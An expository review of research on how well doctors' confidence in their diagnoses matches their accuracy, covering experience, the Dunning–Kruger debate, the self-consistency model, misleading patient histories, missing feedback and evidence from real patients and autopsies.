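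Radiologists can also be fairly realistic about work they have just finished. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, 26 radiologists took ten mock versions of a British specialist examination with a pass mark of 90%. Their average mark was 85%, and the average radiologist passed only four of the ten. They rated their own performance at between 5.8 and 7.0 out of 10, so on average they don't seem to have thought they had passed. Those ratings would be far too low as estimates of their marks, but a 7 may have just meant "reasonably good".

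### What years of practice change

Doctors with more experience tend to feel less doubt. In *Radiologist uncertainty and the interpretation of screening*, a survey of 139 radiologists who read mammograms, those with more years of practice and those who read more mammograms reported less discomfort with uncertainty. But Al Shammari and colleagues found no association between years of experience and confidence in reading chest X-rays.

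*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, the European study of facial melanoma, compared doctors' confidence with their accuracy. The 157 dermatologists and dermatology residents, most of them trained in Italy, judged magnified images of 1,197 pigmented spots on the face. A pathologist had confirmed every diagnosis. The doctors chose one of six diagnoses and rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "not confident", "uncertain" and "confident". In the table, a reading counts as correct if the doctor was right about whether the spot was a melanoma.

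| Experience with the technique | Confident readings (%) | Correct overall (%) | Correct when confident (%) | Correct when not confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 28 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 68.0 |
| 1–4 years | 55 | 71.5 | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| 5–8 years | 60 | 71.0 | 75.9 | 58.7 |
| Over 8 years | 65 | 71.1 | 78.8 | 57.7 |

The most experienced doctors were confident more than twice as often as the beginners but no more accurate (first two columns). Together with the last two columns, this suggests that experience increased overconfidence but also improved discrimination. Beginners were right 8 percentage points more often when confident than when not, and the most experienced doctors were right 21 points more often.

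Suppose a clinic arranged a second opinion for every reading the doctor wasn't confident about. For the most experienced doctors, it would recheck 35% of the readings and catch 53% of the errors. For the beginners, it would recheck 72% of the readings and catch 77% of the errors, barely better than choosing readings at random. The clinic would still miss a larger share of the experienced doctors' errors, almost half compared with just under a quarter of the beginners', because the experienced doctors were confident so much more often.

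More experienced doctors were also better at saying which spots were difficult. Those with over eight years of experience were right on 83% of the spots they called easy and 58% of those they called difficult, compared with 79% and 68% for beginners. Experience also seems to have affected treatment decisions. The most experienced doctors would have left about 19% of the melanomas under observation instead of ordering a biopsy or a special microscope scan, compared with 22–31% in the other groups.

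The results for doctors with five to eight years of experience are a reason not to read too much into this. They recognised 31% of the melanomas when they were confident and 52% when they were not. Both figures come from small numbers, and the two neighbouring experience groups showed the opposite pattern. Each spot also received only about two readings on average, so the four groups didn't all judge the same spots, and some of the differences between them may be due to the images.

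The dermatology experiment by Helm and colleagues avoids that problem because 24 board-certified dermatologists, 31 residents and 14 medical students all saw the same 50 photographs. The dermatologists and residents were about equally accurate and about equally overconfident. The students were less accurate and more overconfident.

Helm's team measured discrimination with a correlation called gamma, which compares each person's right diagnoses with their wrong ones, pair by pair, and ignores pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the right diagnosis had the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong one did. It averaged 0.35 for dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students, which means that the right diagnosis had the higher confidence in roughly 68%, 62% and 54% of these pairs. The students' result could easily have been due to chance.

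The participants also chose whether to do nothing, order further tests, seek a consultation or treat the patient. The dermatologists' choice between doing nothing and doing something was more strongly associated with their confidence (a gamma of 0.53) than the residents' (0.24) or the students' (0.09). This was the only measure on which dermatologists clearly differed from residents. Helm and colleagues take it as a sign of better control over decisions. That may be right, but "doing something" included both treating the patient and asking a colleague, which suit high and low confidence respectively.

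Ten of the photographs showed melanomas. Across all participants, 62.8% of the diagnoses for these photographs were correct, and mean confidence was 69.2%. That gap of about 6 points is no larger than the dermatologists' gap over all the images, so the participants don't seem to have been especially overconfident about melanoma. Only four people, two dermatologists and two residents, got all ten right. In 12.1% of the melanoma answers, the participant missed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing. In about two-thirds of the wrong answers, the participant recommended some kind of action, which in practice might have led to the right diagnosis.

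Experience doesn't always make clinicians better at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones. The experienced nurses in Yang's simulation were no better at this than students, and Friedman's faculty internists were only slightly better than the residents. Dermatologists may have an advantage because they often get a biopsy result for the spots they worried about, whereas a nurse may never learn whether a patient would have collapsed without treatment.

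### The Dunning–Kruger claim

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. They tested volunteers in several fields and asked them to estimate how well they had done. In one experiment, described in *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, 65 college students judged how funny a set of jokes was. The lowest scorers greatly overestimated themselves, while the highest scorers, if anything, underestimated themselves.

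Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that a person needs the same knowledge to give a right answer and to recognise a wrong one. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* quotes their remark about poor performers that "their incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it". Fraundorf and colleagues give the example of an algebra student who has learned the wrong rules, gets a wrong answer, and finds no mistake when checking it with the same rules. A doctor who doesn't know that a certain breast cancer can look like a harmless lump would likewise find no mistake when checking the diagnosis.

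Medical reviewers often cite the effect. Jaspan and colleagues report that overconfidence is more common at lower levels of competence, and Davis's review found that the least skilled assessed themselves least accurately. Potchen's 2006 study of chest X-ray reading also fits, since radiologists who did poorly reported about as much confidence as those who did well.

The dispute is about the usual way of testing the claim. As *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* explains, researchers divide people into quarters by test score, then compare each quarter's average score with its average self-estimate. But test scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom quarter includes both people with little skill and people who had a bad day. Those who had a bad day will seem to have overrated themselves even if they know exactly how good they are.

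Suppose nine doctors each diagnose ten cases. Three have a true accuracy of 60%, three of 70% and three of 80%. By chance, one doctor in each group of three scores 10 points below her true accuracy, one matches it and one scores 10 points above it. When all nine are ranked by score, the bottom three have 50%, 60% and 60%, the middle three have 70% each, and the top three have 80%, 80% and 90%.

The next table shows how far the doctors' self-estimates exceed their scores under three assumptions.

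| Doctors ranked by score | Mean score (%) | Gap if each knows her true accuracy | Gap if each adds 10 points to it | Gap if everyone says 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom three | 57 | +7 | +17 | +13 |
| Middle three | 70 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Top three | 83 | −7 | +3 | −13 |

The lowest scorers overrate themselves most in every column, even though none of the assumptions gives less skilled doctors less insight. Under the first assumption, everyone has perfect self-knowledge, and the pattern comes entirely from regression to the mean, because people with extreme scores have usually had some good or bad luck that won't repeat. Under the second, everyone is equally inclined to overrate themselves. That column looks most like the classic result, with large overestimates at the bottom and nearly correct estimates at the top. Under the third, nobody has any idea how they compare with the others.

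Ten points of luck is a modest assumption, because a doctor whose true accuracy is 70% will often score 60% or 80% on ten cases. The swings are larger in some studies, which use only four vignettes. The limits of the scale also distort the results, as they do in the hard–easy effect. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their explanation on these limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

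Researchers can remove the effect of luck by ranking the doctors on one set of cases and measuring the gap between their self-ratings and their scores on another. On the second set, the bottom three would on average score about 63%, which is their true accuracy. Their gap would disappear if they knew their true accuracy, stay at 10 points if all the doctors overrated themselves equally, and be about 7 points if every doctor said 70%.

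### Which medical findings survive

Luck can't account for the weak relationship in most of Davis's comparisons. In the first version of the example, where physicians know their own skill perfectly and luck causes half of the variation in scores, self-estimates and scores still have a correlation of 0.71. Luck would have to cause 99% of the variation to lower that correlation to 0.1. The finding that the least skilled physicians judged themselves least accurately is less secure, because it tends to appear in any study that ranks physicians by the same scores it uses to check their self-assessments.

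Potchen's result falls in between. If radiologists know their own ability, those who score lowest should be a little less confident, even if bad luck contributed to their scores. In the example, the bottom three say 63% on average and the top three 77%. If the weakest and strongest readers are equally confident, either the difference in their scores was mostly luck or their confidence depended little on their ability. Both groups may have rated themselves as typical radiologists, in which case the weak readers had no less insight than the strong ones.

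Comparisons between groups defined in advance, such as dermatologists and students, are more reliable because a person's score on the test doesn't determine their group. The table shows the results by training for the chest X-ray test of Al Shammari and colleagues.

| Physicians | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology residents | 87.9 | 90.5 | −3 |
| Medical interns | 66.8 | 61.9 | +5 |
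| General practitioners | 65.4 | 59.0 | +6 |
| Family medicine residents | 63.9 | 58.0 | +6 |

The less skilled groups were slightly overconfident and the most skilled group slightly underconfident, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. But the less skilled physicians were aware of their limits. They were about 30 points less accurate than the radiology residents and 22 points less confident, so the difference in confidence was nearly three-quarters of the difference in accuracy. From one X-ray to another, confidence differed by only about a quarter as much as accuracy. These physicians apparently knew much better how well their training had prepared them than which X-rays they were likely to misread.

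The medical students in the dermatology experiment were much more overconfident than the residents and dermatologists. Luck on the test can't explain that difference either, though its size is uncertain because there were only 14 students. The hard–easy effect probably explains part of it, because the same photographs were harder for the students.

Kruger and Dunning's explanation also implies that less skilled people should be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The students' gamma of 0.07 supports this, but in Lakhlifi and colleagues' survey on medical statistics, people with higher scores were worse at spotting their own mistakes. Rahnev showed that simple measures of discrimination tend to rise with accuracy, so the students' gamma may be lower partly because of how often they were wrong. The dermatologists and residents make a fairer comparison because they were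 about equally accurate. The dermatologists' gamma was higher, 0.35 against 0.23, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

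## Why does confidence stay high when a diagnosis is wrong?

Confidence in a diagnosis seems to depend largely on how well the considerations that come to mind agree. Misleading considerations can agree as well as sound ones, so a wrong diagnosis may feel just as convincing as a right one. Repeated readings of the same images support most of this explanation. There are further reasons in clinical work, such as misleading patient histories and the fact that physicians often hear nothing after a mistake. Direct experiments support some of these reasons, while others are only plausible.

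### Confidence as agreement

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, proposed that a person choosing between two answers brings to mind a sample of considerations, picks the answer those considerations favour, and feels confident to the extent that the considerations agree. On this account, confidence is an estimate of how likely the person would be to choose the same answer again with a new sample, and it includes no separate check on whether the answer is true.

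Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, applied this model to experts. Suppose a radiologist samples an odd number *n* of cues, such as the outline of a lump or its density, from an image or from memory. Each cue independently points to the right answer with probability *p*. She goes with the majority, so she is right if at least *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 of the cues point to the right answer. If *h* is the number that do, her chance of being right is

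*P* = Σ [*n*! ÷ (*h*! × (*n* − *h*)!)] × *p*ʰ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from *h* = *m* to *h* = *n*

Her confidence depends on *q*, the share of the sampled cues that favour the answer she chose:

confidence = 1 − √(*q* × (1 − *q*))

This ranges from just over 0.5, when the cues are almost evenly split, to 1, when they all agree. It is an index, not a probability of being right. If she sees the same image months later and has forgotten it, she draws a new sample. The chance that her two decisions differ is

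inconsistency = 2 × *P* × (1 − *P*)

Litvinova and colleagues call a case "kind" if its cues tend to point to the right answer and "wicked" if they tend to point to the wrong one. The table shows an example of each for a radiologist who samples three cues, with *p* at 0.7 for the kind case and 0.3 for the wicked one.

| Cues pointing to the right answer | Her answer | Confidence | How often, kind case (%) | How often, wicked case (%) |
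|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Right | 1.00 | 34.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Right | 0.53 | 44.1 | 18.9 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0.53 | 18.9 | 44.1 |
| 0 | Wrong | 1.00 | 2.7 | 34.3 |

She is right 78% of the time on the kind case and 22% of the time on the wicked case. On the kind case, her mean confidence is 0.73 when she is right and 0.59 when she is wrong, and on the wicked case these two figures are reversed. Her mean confidence across all her answers is 0.70 on both cases, so a colleague who saw only her confidence ratings couldn't tell which case was misleading her.

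Some breast cancers look like harmless lumps. Their smooth edge and round shape both suggest that the lump is benign, so a radiologist who notices both will feel surer of the wrong diagnosis than a colleague who notices only one.

Even a few wicked cases can make confidence a much weaker sign of accuracy. If a fifth of the physician's cases are wicked and the rest are kind, the difference between her mean confidence when right and when wrong shrinks from 0.15 to 0.07. Nearly half of her errors come from those wicked cases. This could be one reason physicians in the experiments with written cases were only slightly more confident when they were right.

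The model also implies that confidence is higher for answers that most people would give. If all experts draw their cues from the same case, strongly one-sided cues will produce both high confidence and wide agreement, whether the cues favor the right diagnosis or a wrong one. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, had already found this pattern with general-knowledge questions. Confidence and accuracy were positively correlated on questions that most people answered correctly and negatively correlated on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat (2011) found the same with perceptual judgments, which are closer to reading an image.

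The high-volume readers in the American mammogram study also fit this pattern. When they decided not to recall a woman, their confidence was more clearly related to the expert panel's opinion than to whether she had cancer.

### The same images, months apart

Litvinova and colleagues tested the model on two existing datasets in which experts had judged the same images twice. The first came from the American mammogram study, in which 102 of the radiologists read a second set of mammograms three to nine months after the first, without knowing that it included images they had already seen. This produced 5,352 repeated readings of 58 mammograms. The typical radiologist reversed their earlier decision on 21% of the repeated images.

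In the second dataset, 13 radiologists and chiropractors checked 300 X-rays of the lower spine for serious abnormalities such as infections, fractures and cancers, then checked the same X-rays again three months later. Fifty of the X-rays showed one. The typical reader reversed 13% of their decisions.

Three of the model's predictions held in both datasets. The more evenly the experts split on an image, the less confident each expert was in their first decision and the more likely they were to reverse it later. Less confident decisions were also more likely to change. None of the experts knew how the others had decided, and the pattern held whether or not the majority was right. The evidence from misleading spine images was weaker because there were few such images and only 13 people read each one.

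The model's fourth prediction was that when an expert gave two conflicting answers to the same image, choosing the more confident one should improve accuracy on kind cases and reduce it on wicked ones. Choosing the more confident answer was more accurate than keeping the first answer on kind cases in both datasets, but it made no clear difference on wicked cases. Over all cases, it was clearly better than choosing between the two answers at random.

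The data therefore support the claim that confidence follows agreement among experts, but they do not confirm the stronger claim that an expert's more confident answer on a misleading image is more likely to be wrong. Litvinova and colleagues suggest that differences between the two sessions may have obscured this effect. In the spine data, for example, median accuracy rose from 86% to 91%.

The mammogram data can't show how confident radiologists would have been when most of them missed a cancer. Every repeated mammogram came from a woman without cancer, so the only possible error was to recall a healthy woman. When most radiologists made that error, the image may have contained something that deserved a closer look, and they may have been right to feel confident about the recall.

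### The wrong side of the face

The oral-cancer study described earlier shows how this might look in practice. The table gives the figures for all seven of its cases of mouth and face disease.

| Case | Mean confidence (1–10) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hairy tongue | 7.2 | 69.8 |
| Pyogenic granuloma (a benign growth) | 7.0 | 63.1 |
| Oral cancer | 6.7 | 62.7 |
| Leukoplakia (a white patch that can become cancerous) | 6.6 | 60.3 |
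| Lichen planus (an inflammatory disease) | 6.9 | 55.2 |
| Shingles | 6.1 | 53.6 |
| Facial nerve palsy | 6.3 | 34.9 |

Participants were slightly more confident about the facial palsy, the worst-answered case, than about shingles, which far more of them recognised.

The palsy was on the left side of the patient's face. The healthy muscles pull the corner of the mouth towards the unaffected side, so an observer may mistake the side that looks distorted for the paralysed one. Ali and colleagues report that most participants recognised a facial palsy, but only 35% chose the right answer, so at least 15% must have recognised the palsy and got the side wrong. For them, most of the evidence fit a facial palsy, and a single misreading made the answer wrong.

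That fits the self-consistency model but doesn't test it. Ali and colleagues did not report how confident people were when they chose the wrong side, or whether that was the most common mistake. The study also provides little evidence about confidence in missed cancers, because the case with the fewest correct answers was not a cancer.

The same data suggest that some people are confident in their errors simply because they give high confidence ratings to everything. Participants who were more confident about one case tended to be more confident about the others, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.73 between pairs of cases. Some of them may have known more, but a habit of giving high or low ratings probably contributed too. Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies of diagnosis and found none that examined such individual differences, although psychologists have found stable differences in other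 tasks.

Cassam (2017), in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, distinguishes overconfidence that is a personal quality, related to arrogance and complacency, from overconfidence that is a by-product of how everyone's mind works. The self-consistency model describes the second kind. Even a modest doctor would be sure of a wrong diagnosis if all her cues pointed to it, though she might rate her confidence at 7 where an arrogant colleague would rate his at 10.

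### Misleading patient histories

Radiologists usually receive a short patient history with an imaging request, and a wrong history can change what they conclude.

In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, Fawver, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested how the quality of clinical histories affects radiologists' decisions. Aiyer and colleagues report that false histories led both novices and experienced readers towards wrong diagnoses while their confidence stayed relatively high. This is direct experimental support for the idea that false histories can cause misplaced confidence. It doesn't mean radiologists should ignore histories, since most real ones are presumably accurate enough to help.

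An experiment by Norman, Brooks and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada helps explain why a false history can be convincing. Expert and novice radiologists judged whether patients had bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways in the lungs. Some films were clear and came with matching histories, which made the histories seem believable. For the difficult films, the researchers invented histories suggesting either bronchiolitis or a healthy patient, and paired each kind with films of both sick and healthy patients.

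The histories changed the radiologists' diagnoses and also which features they reported on the films. A radiologist who had read that a child was wheezing might see signs of bronchiolitis in a shadow that she would otherwise have ignored. She would then think the history and the film were two separate pieces of evidence, when the history had partly shaped how she read the film.

In the example with three cues, suppose one cue is the patient's history, and it determines how she sees the other two. All three then always agree, so her confidence is always 1. If the history is right 70% of the time, she is right 70% of the time too. With three independent cues of the same quality, she would be right more often, 78% of the time, but less confident, with a mean confidence of 0.70.

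This is an extreme case, but it shows that histories can influence what radiologists see. The experiment did not measure confidence separately from the diagnosis, so the claim that this influence also raises their confidence is an inference from the model, although the results of Fawver and colleagues fit it.

### Stopping once a diagnosis fits

Doctors also tend to settle on a diagnosis early and stop looking for alternatives, which is known as premature closure. This could explain why their confidence stays high when they are wrong, because a doctor who has stopped looking is less likely to find evidence against her diagnosis.

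The best evidence comes from *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, which reports three experiments with family physicians in England. In the second experiment, 248 physicians each read two short descriptions of patients with chest pain or constipation. They gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then ask for up to seven more facts before giving a final diagnosis.

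Physicians who were more certain at the start asked for fewer facts and were less likely to change their minds. Each extra point of certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests, 32% lower odds of changing the diagnosis, and slightly fewer alternative diagnoses at the end. The link between certainty and sticking to a diagnosis appeared in all three experiments.

But the researchers measured certainty and did not manipulate it. A physician with good reason to be certain needs fewer facts and should change her mind less often. The descriptions also had an expected first diagnosis but no confirmed final one, so the experiment can't show that the certain physicians made more mistakes. Cassam argues that a correlation between overconfidence and diagnostic error would not prove that one causes the other, and that anyone who blames overconfidence has to show how it leads to errors. Stopping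 too early is a plausible way, and these results are consistent with it but don't establish it.

#### Does a suggestion from someone else add to confidence?

Clinicians may also get a diagnosis from a referral letter, a colleague or a computer. Aiyer and colleagues report that clinicians find early suggestions hard to ignore, have more confidence in them and consider fewer alternatives after receiving one. However, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, one of the two papers that Aiyer and colleagues cite for the added confidence, found no consistent effect.

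The researchers had expected suggestions to reduce certainty. In the first experiment, 194 physicians each gave a first diagnosis for two patients and then saw a list of about 20 possible diseases for one of them. They then received further, ambiguous information. Their certainty in the first diagnosis fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the list had 12 diseases, and physicians who saw it rated the new information as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis.

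The researchers wondered whether physicians had looked for their own diagnosis on the list and taken its presence as confirmation. In the third experiment, with new physicians, they removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among physicians whose first diagnosis was the expected one, 18.9% changed it, compared with 9.4% of those in the second experiment whose list included it and 18.0% of those given no list.

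A list that includes the doctor's own diagnosis may therefore make her hold on to it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison used separate groups recruited at different times, and certainty did not differ significantly between the two kinds of list. Timing probably matters too, since the list that made GPs more accurate in the trial by Kostopoulou's team appeared before they had asked any questions or settled on a diagnosis.

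### More facts, whatever they are worth

In Oskamp's experiment, clinicians' confidence came to exceed their accuracy as they learned more about a patient, but some of the extra information may have been relevant. Aiyer and colleagues cite a stricter experiment from 1992, in which clinicians were more confident when they had extra patient information with no diagnostic value. In another experiment, from 1991, clinicians were more confident when they were given all the available information than when they had to gather it themselves.

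*The self-consistency model of subjective confidence* also allows for confidence to rise with the amount of information that comes to mind, regardless of how consistent that information is. The equations above leave this out, so in them three unanimous cues produce as much confidence as nine. Trusting more information is similar to a statistician trusting a large sample more than a small one. It works well if each new fact bears on the question, but irrelevant facts make the sample seem larger than it is.

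Facts can also seem to support a diagnosis when they don't. Researchers call this information distortion, and the second experiment with English family physicians measured it. The facts that physicians could request were deliberately uninformative, such as no family history of illness or a normal resting electrocardiogram. The physicians rated how strongly each fact supported their first diagnosis, from 0 (no support) to 10 (strong support).

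On average, physicians rated the neutral facts' support for their first diagnosis at around 6. Each extra point of initial certainty was associated with a rating about half a point higher, so a physician who began at 8 would tend to rate the same facts about two points higher than one who began at 4. After seeing the facts, physicians became more certain of their first diagnosis by 0.4 points on average. Certainty could make neutral facts look favourable, which could in turn make physicians more certain.

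The increase came entirely from physicians who had first diagnosed something harmless. Their certainty rose by 1.2 points, while certainty fell by 0.4 among those who had first diagnosed a serious disease. In the constipation case, physicians without a list rated the support from the same facts at an average of 7.3 if they suspected irritable bowel syndrome and 3.2 if they suspected bowel cancer.

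Some of this may be good reasoning. One of the facts, that the patient had no blood in the stool, is weak evidence against cancer and for irritable bowel syndrome. A normal electrocardiogram is likewise weak evidence against angina. The researchers designed the facts to be neutral but concede that physicians did not treat them that way. The ratings may therefore overstate how much physicians distorted the evidence.

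Still, initial certainty was linked to perceived support even after the researchers adjusted for how serious the first diagnosis was. Aiyer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which experienced physicians distorted neutral information less than novices did. These experiments provide reasonable evidence that doctors read neutral facts as support for what they already believe, although none randomly assigned physicians to feel certain.

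### When no news seems like good news

Berner and Graber trace overconfidence both to how physicians think and to the system they work in. One of their main arguments is that physicians rarely find out when they were wrong. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may get better anyway or go to another doctor, and the first doctor, hearing nothing more, may assume the diagnosis was right.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 diagnoses and 15 are wrong, the upper end of the error rate that CBS News quoted from Berner and Graber in 2008. If she hears about only three of the errors and assumes her other diagnoses were right, she will think she was right 97 times instead of 85. She would be overconfident by 12 percentage points, even if she were neither vain nor careless, because she never heard about the other 12 errors.

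Missing feedback would also affect which cases a physician doubts. If the same misleading sign has fooled her ten times and she never found out, she has no reason to trust it less the eleventh time, so similar cases could keep leading her to the same mistake. Berner told CBS News that misdiagnosed cases are often the ones physicians consider routine, which are also the ones they have least reason to follow up.

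According to Berner and Graber, many clinicians "find it inconceivable" that their own error rate could match the published figures. They believe that mistakes are rare and that less careful colleagues make them. This belief fits the argument, but doctors might hold it for other reasons, such as pride, and it would be sensible for a doctor who really is better than average.

A lack of feedback is a plausible cause of doctors' overconfidence. Aiyer and colleagues note that some experiments found better calibration when trainees received feedback. But those experiments don't show that a lack of feedback in hospitals and clinics caused the overconfidence. Aiyer and colleagues write that the effect of patient outcomes on doctors' later confidence is still unexplored.

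Other results suggest that a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. Audit reports did not clearly help radiologists in Cook's survey estimate their own performance. In the dermatology experiment, medical students were more overconfident than dermatologists, although the students had treated too few patients to have been misled by years without feedback.

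## Do the findings hold for real patients?

Some of the findings hold for real patients. Doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis are right more often than doctors who don't, though they are still sometimes wrong. The extreme overconfidence seen in some experiments is less likely to occur with real patients, because it depended on how hard the cases were.

Most of the experiments described so far used short written cases, which researchers often chose for their difficulty. The physicians had no patient to examine, no colleague to ask and nothing to lose by being wrong. Written cases are easier to diagnose than real ones in some ways and harder in others. They include correctly described findings that a physician in a clinic might miss by not asking the right question. But physicians have to diagnose a written case at once, whereas in a clinic they can start treatment, see whether it helps and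 revise the diagnosis a few days later.

### Certainty at the time of the decision

Researchers have seldom asked doctors how sure they are while treating a patient. A 2019 systematic review found only nine studies that recorded clinicians' certainty in real time, all using some kind of rating scale. Two years later, some of the same researchers still listed it as an open question whether such ratings are related to patients' outcomes. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021), they suggest that others may have avoided the subject because real patients vary so much and because it is hard to connect one decision with a later outcome such as death in hospital.

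A study by Chen and colleagues shows that ordinary records contain little information about whether doctors know when their diagnoses are wrong. The researchers examined the notes of 850 patients admitted from the emergency department to the Royal London Hospital in March 2019. Doctors below consultant grade wrote a single diagnosis for 420 patients and expressed no doubt in 309 of these notes (74%). When they listed several diagnoses, they expressed doubt in 346 of 430 notes (80%).

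A doctor who wrote only "pneumonia" in the notes may have been sure of the diagnosis or may just have been busy. A fifth of the single diagnoses only named a symptom (such as "chest pain"), a physical sign or a laboratory result, which leaves little to be unsure about. The researchers also couldn't link the notes to the final diagnoses, so they couldn't measure how often the doctors were right.

### Breathless patients in the emergency department

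The most encouraging evidence comes from patients with sudden breathlessness. JournalFeed's *Why We Use BNP Plus Clinical Judgment* reproduces the results of a seven-centre study designed to evaluate a blood test for heart failure. Emergency physicians estimated the probability that each of 1,538 patients had heart failure. Two cardiologists who didn't know the blood test results later concluded that 722 of the patients (47%) had it.

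When the physicians were at least 80% sure that a patient had heart failure, they were right roughly 92% of the time. These patients included about 354 with heart failure, or 49% of all those who had it, and about 33 without it, or 4% of the others. Among the remaining patients, about 32% had heart failure. High certainty was therefore a good guide and showed no sign of being exaggerated.

Doctors' doubt also seems to have been justified. A journal club at Washington University in St. Louis summarises a similar study in which doctors put the probability of heart failure between 21% and 79% for 185 patients (31%). Of these patients, 56% had it, about what we would expect if the estimates averaged around 50%. The patients whose doctors were uncertain stayed in hospital longer and were more likely to die. Uncertainty may have delayed their treatment, but sicker patients may also be harder to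 diagnose.

These results fit the idea that physicians bring the level of confidence that suits their ordinary work to an experiment. Emergency physicians see breathless patients every day, and the sample was not deliberately filled with rare diseases. But the task was easier than an open diagnosis because the study named the disease. In an open diagnosis, a doctor might not think of heart failure at all, so her confidence in it could not be measured. The cardiologists' verdict is also open to incorporation bias if they read the emergency physicians' notes.

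The same problem is more serious in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, which followed residents through 55 real cases. The residents rated 67% of their final diagnoses "practically certain", and 93% of the final diagnoses agreed with the senior physician's. This agreement may not mean that the residents' confidence was justified, because a senior physician who sees the same test results, and perhaps hears the resident's opinion first, may make the same mistake.

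### What autopsies found

An autopsy doesn't depend on the treating doctors' opinion in this way. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, reviewed the records of patients who died in a hospital's medical intensive care unit in 1998 and 1999. Of the 270 patients, 126 had an autopsy. The researchers graded the certainty of each diagnosis before death as complete, slightly uncertain or very uncertain. Three intensive care specialists then judged whether the autopsy had confirmed the diagnosis or revealed something new, and whether any new finding would probably have affected treatment.

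The conference report of the study, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), gives the results as percentages, which imply these numbers of patients:

| Certainty before death | Patients | Diagnosis fully confirmed | New finding, treatment unaffected | New finding, treatment would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58 | 35 (60%) | 18 (31%) | 5 (9%) |
| Minor uncertainty | 30 | 12 (40%) | 15 (50%) | 3 (10%) |
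| Major uncertainty | 38 | 13 (34%) | 21 (55%) | 4 (11%) |

In the study by Podbregar and colleagues, the share of diagnoses confirmed at autopsy fell with each step down in certainty. They conclude that no level of certainty could predict the autopsy findings, because the differences were not statistically significant. This is too pessimistic about the confirmed diagnoses. A test of the whole table gives a p-value of about 0.11, but comparing only confirmed with unconfirmed diagnoses gives about 0.03. The second p-value deserves less trust because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data.

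Their conclusion is more convincing for the errors that might have caused a death. If the hospital had done autopsies only on the 68 patients with some diagnostic uncertainty, it would have done 54% of the autopsies and found seven of the 12 treatable errors (58%), hardly better than choosing the same number of patients at random. But with only 12 such errors, the study could easily have missed a twofold difference between the groups.

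The specialists counted any relevant new disease as an error, so the 40% figure doesn't show how often intensive care doctors are mistaken when they are completely certain. A patient whose doctors correctly diagnosed a heart attack but missed an infection could appear in the "new finding" columns, even though the doctors were justified in being sure about the heart attack. The certainty grades also came from a retrospective review of records, so they may reflect how conclusive the tests were more than how sure any doctor felt at the bedside.

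#### Who gets an autopsy?

The patients who had autopsies were unusual even among those who died. They were six years younger on average and tended to have had shorter stays. Of the 270 patients, 16 had a very uncertain diagnosis and no chronic disease, and 15 of those 16 had an autopsy. Doctors evidently wanted an explanation for deaths that puzzled them, so the autopsy sample contains too many uncertain diagnoses.

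That alone would not distort the comparison between certain and uncertain diagnoses. But there must also have been a reason to autopsy patients whose diagnosis seemed certain. If the reason was an unexpected turn in the illness, these patients would be more likely than others to have had an undiscovered disease, and certainty would seem less reliable than it was.

About 80% of the patients treated in the unit survived, so the study could not include them. Since a correct diagnosis presumably helps people survive, errors are probably more common among those who died. Autopsies can show that diagnoses doctors were certain of are sometimes wrong in ways that matter, but not how often this happens among all patients.

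### How likely is pneumonia?

Doctors can also misjudge the probability of a disease before they make a diagnosis. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted in 2009) compared physicians' estimates of the probability of pneumonia with X-ray results in patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability, but their estimates were still informative, much like Dr B's confidence ratings in the invented example. They recognised which symptoms made pneumonia more or less likely, and they seemed to take proper account of how common it was.

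*Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, a later paper by the same two researchers, offers a possible reason. It reports that physicians misused normal findings in patients with a cough. A normal finding can be good evidence against pneumonia, so a physician who gives it too little weight will overestimate the chance of pneumonia. The researchers suggest that patients may contribute to this by talking mostly about what is wrong with them.

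In a much larger American survey, practitioners overestimated the probability of several diseases. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) covers 553 practitioners, most of them physicians and about half still in residency, who estimated the probability of disease in four situations. These were written cases too, but they described routine primary care problems. The patient with possible pneumonia, for example, was a 35-year-old woman who smoked and had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds on one side. An expert panel set the correct probability ranges from published research.

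The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the range supported by the evidence in brackets.

| Disease and test | Before the test (%) | After a positive result (%) | After a negative result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80 (25–42) | 95 (46–65) | 50 (10–19) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5 (0.2–0.3) | 50 (3–9) | 5 (under 0.05) |
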